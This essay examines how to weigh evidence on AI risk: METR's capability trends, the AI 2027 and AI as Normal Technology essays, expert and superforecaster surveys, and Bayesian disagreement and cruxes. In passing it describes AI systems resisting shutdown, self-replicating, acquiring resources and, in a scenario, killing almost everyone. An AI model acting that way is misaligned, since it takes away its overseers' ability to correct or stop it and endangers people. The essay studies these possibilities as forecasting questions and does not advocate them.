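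For AI capabilities in general, the best-known measure of how fast evidence ages comes from METR. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it estimated the length of task, mostly in software, that an AI model completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that it doubles about every 3.6 months. A year contains three and a third such periods, so the length grows about tenfold:

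> 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

At that rate, evidence six months old understates the length of task that software agents can complete by a factor of about three, and evidence two years old by a factor of about a hundred. METR put that length at about an hour in March 2025 and, on newer and harder tasks, at up to 27 hours for the public models of November 2026. Those two estimates alone imply a doubling about every 4.2 months, so the exact rate depends on which models and tasks are compared. At either rate, year-old test results are a poor guide to what software agents can do now.

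The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stopped collecting evidence in December 2025. If METR's rate has held since then, models can now complete software tasks about ten times as long as those in the report's evidence. This wouldn't make the report wrong or mean that every risk in it has grown tenfold.

Several things stop the rate from carrying over to other fields. Developers can train models on vast numbers of programming attempts because a computer can check at once whether a program works, but nobody can check a new vaccine or a management decision that way. A model that succeeds half the time is also useful to a programmer who can discard the failures, but not to a hospital that can't. And much of the world's work depends on physical processes that better software doesn't speed up, such as growing cells in a dish, which takes days.

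Active Site's laboratory trial took place in mid-2025, and the length of software tasks that models can do has grown well over tenfold since then. Novices' performance in the laboratory may not have improved as much, because AI had helped them much less there than on the computer. It may still have improved, since newer models may make fewer mistakes. The trial is good evidence about the models it tested, but weak evidence for either side about the present ones.

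Other parts of a risk assessment go out of date more slowly. The number of people who want to commit mass murder probably doesn't double every few months, and neither does the time it takes to replace a power station's control system. An assessor can reasonably combine a decade-old figure with one from last month, but it would be a mistake to treat the whole assessment as being as up to date as its newest figure.

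Old evidence can also become harder to replace. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of December 6 that the NSA had shut down the AI companies' research on breaking cryptography and had proposed a "first look" at any future findings. If the report is right, outside experts may have to keep using evidence they know is old, while a few officials have newer evidence.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

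Two essays from April 2025 show how much an assessment of urgency can depend on the timescale an author considers. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, is a month-by-month scenario. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did.

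In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company has by early 2027 built AI systems that program better than any human. It uses them for AI research, each generation helps build the next more quickly, and by about the end of the year they far exceed humans at almost everything. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company and the government keep racing against China, and the AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the company and the government slow down, and the systems are rebuilt so that people can oversee them.

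This scenario doesn't need the rest of the economy to adopt AI quickly, at least at first, because the most important user is the company that makes it. That company has no customers to persuade and few regulations to satisfy before it uses its own AI. The decisive events are over by the time ordinary firms have reorganized themselves. In this scenario, annual risk would rise much faster than it does in the second row of the table of annual risks.

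Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and changing how people and organizations work, which is slow. They point out that factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and production. They expect safety rules, liability and caution to slow AI's use where mistakes have serious consequences. They also doubt that intelligence alone gives a system much power. In their view, institutions will have time to adapt, and governments should focus on making society resilient instead of trying to stop the technology from spreading.

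Kokotajlo and colleagues extrapolate from a few years of rapid progress in computing and AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor draw on more than a century of industrial history. Because that history concerns how people and organizations behave, it has not gone out of date the way a benchmark does. The two sides mainly disagree about whether AI systems could do enough on their own, inside a few companies, to make that history irrelevant.

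In November 2025 contributors to both essays published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", meaning roughly a system that can do everything people can. They also agreed that such a system, if it arrived and people deployed it in the near future, would not be a normal technology. They thought it might not arrive this decade, and that AI might keep failing at mundane tasks even after mastering most existing benchmarks. They all considered aligning AI with human intentions an unsolved problem, opposed giving AI control of critical systems, and wanted more transparency from developers and more expertise in government. They thought that a secret, runaway acceleration of AI research would be bad and that governments should watch for it.

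The two groups agree on a lot, although commentators often treat them as opposites. Their agreement also makes the dispute hard to settle by watching the economy, because both expect the years before strong AGI to look fairly ordinary. *AI 2027* describes turmoil in the market for junior programmers in late 2026, when AI has taken some jobs and created others. The payroll figures for young Americans in exposed occupations are consistent with that description. They are equally consistent with *AI as Normal Technology*, and so is the French Treasury's finding in June 2026 that firms still made only modest use of AI.

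The AI Futures Project has revised its dates more than once. At publication, its most likely year was roughly 2027, and its median estimates were somewhat later. In December 2025 it released a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than the previous model had, mostly because it now expected AI to help less with the research leading up to that point. When it graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In spring 2026 it moved its dates earlier. METR's November result supports the project's view of the speed of progress in software, but the scenario's decisive events are set in 2027, so no one can yet say whether they will happen.

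Narayanan and Kapoor have clarified their position more than they have changed it. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. AI has spread slowly through ordinary firms, much as they expected. Progress in mathematics is harder for them to explain. US agencies now credit AI models with solving some of the field's most complex open problems, and a mathematical result can matter before many people have adopted anything. For example, an attacker with a method for breaking a common code would not have to wait for industry to reorganize.

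Their main argument also has an uncomfortable implication in this case, because organizations that are slow to adopt new technology will also be slow to adopt new defenses. The two AI companies found the weaknesses within months, but Britain is giving its most important systems until the end of 2030 to move to cryptography that was standardized in 2024. Slow adoption reassures people who worry about sudden mass unemployment, because it leaves time to respond, but it gives those responsible for replacing the cryptography a reason to start now, even if AI turns out to be as normal as electricity.

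## Which experts are asked and how the question is put

Two estimates can still disagree after they are put on the same time horizon. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI specialists, and those with relevant expertise gave "weapons and cyberattacks" a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people for the Forecasting Research Institute, and their median forecast gave a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 a 0.3% chance. The first figure is 70 times the second, and a reader could easily conclude that one panel is badly wrong.

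### How each panel worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over repeated rounds, as SaferAI did for one of its cyberattack scenarios. The experts in Saeri's study exchanged their answers and reasons anonymously and in writing. Anonymity allows a junior researcher to contradict a famous one without risk. The rounds also help remove disagreements that arise only because people understood a question differently.

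This study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. They rated 24 kinds of AI risk, but each person rated severity only for the risks they claimed to know about. Eighty-four people claimed to know about weapons and cyberattacks. Each rater divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to September 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable such as the global collapse of democracy.

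On average, the experts put the probability of catastrophe at 21% if organizations took no new measures against AI risks, and at 12% if they took "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. The 95% interval for the first average is 15.1% to 27.5%. It shows how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, not how unsure each expert was.

The institute's panel had 30 superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They estimated the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Accidental laboratory leaks counted, and AI did not have to be involved. The middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

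### Converting one estimate into the other

The time horizon is the easiest difference to remove. If the chance of an outbreak is 0.3% every year, the chance of at least one in five years is

> 1 − 0.997^5 ≈ 1.5%

The gap shrinks from 70-fold to 14-fold. Several other differences remain:

| | Delphi study | Outbreak forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Harms included | Cyberattacks and weapons of every kind | Disease outbreaks |
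| Role of AI | Required | Not required |
| Deaths | More than 1 million | At least 100,000 |
| Damage | More than $100 billion | At least $1 trillion |
| Other harms that qualify | Collapse of infrastructure, rights or democracy, among others | None |
| Figure reported | Mean | Median |
| Panel | AI risk specialists | Superforecasters, biosecurity experts, virologists |
| Proven forecasting record | Not required | Superforecasters only |

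The institute's survey sets a lower threshold for deaths than the Delphi study but a higher one for damage. An outbreak that killed 300,000 people and cost little would count only in the institute's survey, and a cyberattack that did $200 billion in damage but killed nobody would count only in the Delphi study.

The damage threshold probably matters more. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. One panel member still wrote that cyberattacks had passed the catastrophic level, which this person put at $20 billion a year, apparently by dividing $100 billion over the five years. On that reading, the accumulated damage from ordinary cybercrime counts as a "catastrophe", and its probability is close to 100%. If eight of the 84 experts had read the question this way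 and answered 100%, the other 76 would have needed to average only 13% to produce the published mean.

Extreme answers also affect means more than medians. If five people forecast 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, their median is 0.3% and their mean is about 2.3%. Reporting the mean instead of the median can therefore make the same panel look more than seven times as worried. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so readers can calculate the medians.

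Some differences can't be converted. We can't tell how much of the 21% concerns disease, because nobody asked the experts to separate it from cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. We also can't tell how much of the 0.3% comes from AI. Neither panel answered the other's question, so we don't know what the AI specialists would have said about outbreaks. The two estimates can both be right, for instance if most of the 21% consists of very expensive cyberattacks.

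This matters for how a government uses the numbers. On the web page presenting the Delphi study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers write that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The guidelines they cite in the paper are for dams, where the main concern is a flood that kills people, whereas much of the harm in the Delphi panel's catastrophe may be financial. The researchers also warn in the paper that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", so comparing them with an engineering limit is hard to defend.

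### Forecasts before and after a trial

Experts rarely get to check a forecast about AI and biology against a result. Parry and colleagues arranged for that to happen. Before anyone on their panel knew the outcome of Active Site's trial with 153 novices, they asked what share of each group would complete all three core laboratory tasks. These were the median answers:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
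|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most people expected the novices to do better than they did, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off. Perhaps people who have practiced a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn, though the survey didn't test that explanation. With only 17 virologists, the differences between groups were not statistically significant. When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from the answers, the groups stayed in the same order more than three-quarters of the time.

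Which group looks more accurate also depends on which forecast is scored. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate, and the virologists' imply an increase of a third. In the trial, the AI group did slightly worse than the control group, so the virologists came closer on the relative effect of AI, even though they badly misjudged how many novices would succeed. That misjudgment matters to an official who wants to know how many people can make a virus, but the relative effect is more important for judging what a chatbot adds.

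Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 panel members answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

This is a small revision for a panel that had expected AI to more than double the novices' success. The panel's answers about an imaginary future trial suggest a reason. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, the median forecast of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, or roughly double. If half the novices succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. These answers fit a simple model in which 0.1 percentage points of the original risk are proportional to novices' success and the other 0.2 points have nothing to do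 with it:

> 5% succeed: 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3%
>
> 25% succeed: 0.2 + (5 × 0.1) = 0.7%
>
> 50% succeed: 0.2 + (10 × 0.1) = 1.2%

The model would explain the numbers, because if two-thirds of the risk comes from laboratory accidents, trained scientists and governments, even a dramatic result about novices can change the estimate for only the remaining third. But the panelists may not have reasoned this way, and the medians for different questions may come from different people.

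The forecasts also moved closer together after the trial. Parry and colleagues see this as a sign that more information builds consensus, and it may be. However, panel members had learned one another's forecasts as well as the trial's result, so some may have moved toward the group. The survey can't separate the two influences, and closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy.

Hypothetical questions have their own weakness, because the answers may not match the estimates experts give once the condition is met. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, released in July 2025, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% on the assumption that an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants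 expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. The next panel still started from 0.3%, rather than the roughly 1.5% one might expect.

The second panel had more superforecasters and a different mix of experts, so it's possible that nobody contradicted themselves. People may also react more strongly to an alarming capability when a question draws attention to it than when they hear about it among other news. If so, the 0.7% forecast may overstate how worried the panel would be if a later trial found fivefold uplift. The panel didn't expect such a result soon. Its median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

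### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute had compared superforecasters with experts before, on much larger questions. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with people of their own type, and finally joined mixed groups before forecasting again.

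The first two rows below come from *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the institute's research director. The third comes from 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
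| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts in the last row are specialists in AI. The gap between experts and superforecasters is about twofold for the first event, sixfold for the second and eightfold for the third, so the two groups disagreed most about the most extreme outcomes. Karger suggests that superforecasters may not know enough about these subjects, or that experts may be biased toward thinking the risks are high. He also admits that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so both groups' estimates could be too high or too low.

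No one can score such forecasts in a reasonable time either. Suppose one group thinks a disaster has a 0.3% chance of happening each year and another thinks the chance is 3%. The probability of a decade without the disaster is 97% if the first group is right and 74% if the second is. Ten years without it would therefore favor the first group only slightly, even though its estimate is a tenth of the other's.

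### Whose record is better

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, compared them with the forecasts and found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of that progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given that an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%.

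Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology, and here the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50.

In these examples the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI benchmarks, where change came quickly, but less accurate on hydrogen, where it didn't. The laboratory trial fits this pattern, since the superforecasters expected the least from novices and from AI, and little happened. Across the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate.

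Expecting little change works well for most questions. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur. But the same habit would produce a low estimate of the risk of extinction from AI whether or not the danger was real, so a good record on ordinary questions is little evidence of whether the 0.38% estimate is right. The institute found that the participants who were most accurate on short-run questions were not consistently more or less worried about long-run risk than the rest.

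The forecasting record is more useful for shorter-range questions. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for a very hard mathematics benchmark was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low for a test of hacking skills and about 13 points too low for simple computer tasks. New AI capabilities in software may therefore arrive earlier than the typical forecast. The laboratory trial and the hydrogen forecasts suggest more caution where results depend on physical work, though these are only two cases.

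Asking many experts and superforecasters may matter more than choosing between the two groups. The median of all the tournament's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, while the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Taking the median cancels out errors that people make in different directions, but it can't correct errors they share, such as underestimating AI.

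### What the words in the question do

Surveys can also go wrong in how they present a question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring among their limitations. Anchoring occurs when a number mentioned in the question pulls answers toward it. Saeri and colleagues tried to avoid this by not stating the cost of "pragmatic" measures. As a result, one expert may have imagined a few new rules and another a large international program, and the 12% is an average over unspecified policies.

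Even the people running a survey can misread what its answers mean. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI every month. It later revised its *Introducing LEAP* announcement and the accompanying report because they had presented one question incorrectly. That question asked people to predict what a panel would later conclude, not how likely the event itself was. For example, a forecaster might be certain that AI progress will be moderate but expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. She should then answer 20%, even though she thinks rapid progress has no chance of happening. A journalist who reported her answer as "a 20% chance of rapid progress" would misstate her view.

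AI researchers' median forecast for human-level AI moved from 2061 in one survey to 2047 in a later one, but some of that change could have come from different people answering. Surveying the same people each time shows whether individuals changed their minds.

### Who ends up on the panel

Panels attract people who care about the subject. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people by email or through a colleague's referral, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. All participants needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial research contributions. But the researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and may be especially worried about the risks they specialize in.

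A survey's result can change substantially if some experts are more willing to answer than others. Imagine 1,000 qualified experts, of whom 200 put the chance of some catastrophe at 40% and 800 put it at 5%. Their average is 12%. If 40% of the more worried group and 10% of the others reply, 80 people from each group take part. The survey average is then 22.5%, almost double the average for all 1,000, even though every respondent is qualified and honest.

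The Delphi study includes a partial check on the effect of specialization, because all 272 participants, whatever their field, chose the three risks that concerned them most. Of these participants, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk, so the specialists were not alone in ranking it highly. This supports its position relative to the other 23 risks but doesn't show whether 21% is too high, because the whole panel might be more worried than experts who never signed up.

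The Forecasting Research Institute's panels are selected too. It invites superforecasters because they have done well in tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, and they may be unusually skeptical of dramatic claims. Recruitment can also determine how much a panel disagrees. In 2023 the institute recruited 22 people because they already disagreed about AI. One side forecast a 20% chance of existential catastrophe and the other 0.12%, a far wider gap than in the tournament.

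### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

People disagree about who counts as an expert on AI risk, because those who build AI systems and those who study their dangers know different things. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several ideas from safety research and how much they agreed with common objections to that research. One idea was instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

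People who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field also found that respondents' beliefs clustered. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that people could turn off if it misbehaved, and others saw it as an agent that might resist. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

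Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, which means that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. There are also other ways to explain it:

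- **Worry may come first.** Someone who already fears AI has a reason to read safety research and learn its terms, while someone who thinks the fear is silly does not.
- **Both may come from belonging to a group.** About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, which also funded the survey. They knew the terms and were far more worried than the others, and a small group like that can produce much of a weak correlation.
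- **The sample may be unusual.** About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more willing to do so.

Field's own experiment offers some evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity causes skepticism. Each respondent read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Their views barely changed, and Field could not distinguish the effect of the warnings from chance. But the texts were short and only 87 people reached the questions that followed, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of longer study.

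The same reasoning could be applied to the worried experts, who were slightly less familiar than others with standard machine-learning concepts. A skeptic could say that their fear comes from not knowing how AI systems work. To test whether a lack of knowledge explains either side's views, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a proper course in safety research or machine learning and see whether their views changed.

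More than three-quarters of the respondents, including many who thought the risks were overstated, agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If Field had asked only that question, the survey would have found near-consensus among the people whose disagreement it was meant to explain.

### What assessors stand to gain

Critics accuse AI developers of both exaggerating risk and playing it down. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s remark that some of the grandest claims about AI may be made "with at least one eye on marketing". When a company's leaders say that its product may soon outthink humanity, they are also telling investors that it is powerful. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on the institute's monthly surveys, gives some support to the charge of exaggeration, because most experts expected much slower progress than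 the leaders of AI companies predicted. But according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the experts still thought AI would be as important as electricity by 2040.

Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer who slows down to make a model safer loses business, while everyone shares the benefits. They think this tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules or to offer to regulate themselves instead.

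Both charges can be true of the same company because they concern different claims. It may gain by telling investors that AI will soon be extremely powerful and by telling regulators that its own safeguards are good enough. So it helps to ask how much a statement would hurt the company that makes it. A warning about what AI in general might do in ten years does the company little harm and may even attract investors. An admission that a model now on sale has a dangerous flaw could drive customers away, so it deserves more weight.

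People outside the AI companies have interests too. Researchers who study catastrophic risks get more funding and attention when others take those risks seriously, and a forecasting institute benefits when officials value forecasts. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, and two of the bank's employees are co-authors. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the data, analysis or reporting. Only nine panel members said they worked for a leading AI company, so the companies' interests can't have moved the averages much.

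Comparing company leaders' views with those of independent experts is a reasonable check on exaggeration, but experts have also underestimated AI progress. By 2025, a model had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. If someone at an AI company had confidently predicted this in 2022, it would have looked like marketing, and both groups in the tournament would have thought it very unlikely.

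## Disagreement that remains when experts answer the same question

Some of the gap between worried experts and skeptical forecasters comes from who sits on the panel and how the organizers word the question. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute removed most of the differences in wording by giving 22 people, recruited for their opposing views, the same question and definitions. After they had argued for eight weeks, the median forecast of the worried participants was still more than 160 times that of the skeptics. Under a basic rule of probability, people can stay this far apart even if nobody reasons badly.

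### Two ways to disagree about the same evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a person should change a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rule is:

> new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds express the person's prior, the probability they gave the claim before seeing this evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence bears on the claim, and is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

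Suppose Anna thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and Ben thinks there is a 0.1% chance. Researchers then report that an AI system tried to copy itself to another computer. Anna and Ben agree that such a report is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't, so each triples their odds. Anna's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of about 43%. Ben's rise from about 0.001 to 0.003, a probability of about 0.3%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to 43, even though they both accept the report, interpret it the same way and update correctly.

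Anna's odds were about 250 times Ben's both before and after the report. Evidence that two people interpret the same way multiplies both their odds by the same number, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Enough such evidence can still bring their probabilities close together. If Anna starts at 20% and Ben at 0.1%, ten independent reports that each double the odds would take Anna to 99.6% and Ben to 51%. Twenty would take both above 99.9%.

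Now suppose both start at 10%. Anna thinks the report is five times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't, so she moves to 36%. Ben thinks researchers who look hard enough will get such a report from any capable system, dangerous or not, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and he stays at 10%. A third colleague sees the report as a sign that safety testing works, so he gives it a ratio of one half and drops to about 5%.

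Priors reflect earlier evidence and a choice of what to compare AI with, so they are not arbitrary. Someone who considers how often an invention has wiped out humanity will start with an estimate of the risk of extinction near zero, while someone who considers what happened to other large animals when humans arrived will start much higher.

Another expert's forecast is also evidence. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with the same priors must assign identical probabilities if those probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge among them. The paper also notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. So when two experts know each other's forecasts and still disagree, either they started from different priors or at least one doubts the other's reasoning.

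### Eight weeks on one question

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the 2023 project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and identify evidence that would change their minds. The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the institute's earlier tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organizers expected each to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

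Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse in which the world's annual output stayed below $1 trillion, or its population below one million, for at least a million years. In April and May 2023 the participants debated in an online forum. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and the two summarized each other's views. The skeptics also read recommended material on AI risk, and most of them attended sessions where they could question specialists. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

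| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six cited the political response to AI, since GPT-4 had just come out and regulators and the public were starting to take notice. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. The least worried member of the concerned group still ended with a higher forecast than the most worried skeptic.

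The strict definition of existential catastrophe could have produced the gap if the skeptics merely thought a few people would survive. So the organizers also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median forecast was 1%, about ten times their forecast for existential catastrophe, but the concerned group's was 32%.

### Did they understand each other?

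Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement, including that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other's arguments. At the end of the project, they asked each participant for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics' arguments for worry included rapid progress, the technical difficulty of alignment and commercial pressure on developers, and largely matched those the concerned group gave. The concerned group could also explain the skeptics' arguments that extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard.

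Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and a person can list an argument without appreciating its force. Still, the result counts against Field's suggestion that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, since these skeptics spent weeks on the arguments and their median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

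Opponents in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and about 41% said it was complicated.

### What a crux can settle

Perhaps the two groups expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case they would come to agree as events unfolded. To test this second explanation, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change a person's view of the disputed issue. The organizers and participants came up with about 250 ideas, and participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising questions and about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated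 the probability of an event and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it happened. The organizers then calculated each person's forecast of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe an ideal crux. In their example, one person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They differ only because the first gives that growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%, so they would agree almost exactly in 2030, when they knew whether it had happened.

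No real question came close to this. The best one asked whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could do three things: devise ways to replicate themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. The table shows the pair of participants for whom this question had a typical effect. The names are aliases.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
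|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Combining Blake's and Yael's probabilities gives about a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues use, learning the answer would remove about 5% of the pair's disagreement on average. A plain average of the two possible gaps gives a similar result, falling from 22.7 points to 21.7. But Blake's estimate would hardly change in either case, and if the evaluators did find the abilities, the two would be further apart than before.

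Even this small improvement depends on whose probability we use. If we use Yael's 31.5%, the average gap after the answer is 22.7 points, the same as today, compared with 20.9 points if we use Blake's 15%. The gap narrows with Blake's figure because Blake thinks that the evaluators will probably find nothing and that Yael will then worry less.

A person who reasons consistently can't expect future evidence to move her forecast in a particular direction, because if she expected that, she should move it now. Her current forecast must therefore equal the average of the forecasts she would make after each possible answer to a crux, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. If both sides give each answer the same probability, their weights are the same, so the average difference between their forecasts after the answer must equal the difference today.

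Rosenberg and colleagues give one example of a strong crux for each side, each with a 20% chance of a "yes". They are separate examples, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if we treat them as one event that reassures the concerned person and alarms the skeptic:

| | Concerned | Skeptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| If yes (20% chance) | 6.2% | 3.37% | 2.83 points |
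| If no (80% chance) | 29.7% | 0.41% | 29.29 points |

> average gap = (0.2 × 2.83) + (0.8 × 29.29) ≈ 24 points

Both people would learn something, but the average gap between their forecasts would stay the same. There is one chance in five that they will nearly agree and four chances in five that they will disagree more than they do now. The gap here is the concerned forecast minus the skeptical one, so it can be negative. If some answer reversed which forecast was higher, the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign, would grow. So a crux can narrow a gap in percentage points on average only when the two sides disagree about how likely the event is.

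Disagreeing about how likely an event is can also widen the gap. One question asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their own estimates of the risk. In the typical pair, the concerned participant forecast a 30% risk of catastrophe and gave this event a 20% chance. Their risk forecast would fall to 15% if the event happened and rise to about 34% if it didn't. The skeptic gave the event a 1% chance and wouldn't have changed their risk forecast either way. On average, learning the answer would widen the pair's 30-point gap to about 33 points.

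A question that widens the gap may still be worth answering. Rosenberg and colleagues measure a question's value of information, which is how much the answer would reduce one person's uncertainty on average. They compare it with knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The two cruxes in the table above are about 5% as informative as that knowledge for the concerned person and almost 10% as informative for the skeptic. For at least half the people in each group, the most informative question was about that informative.

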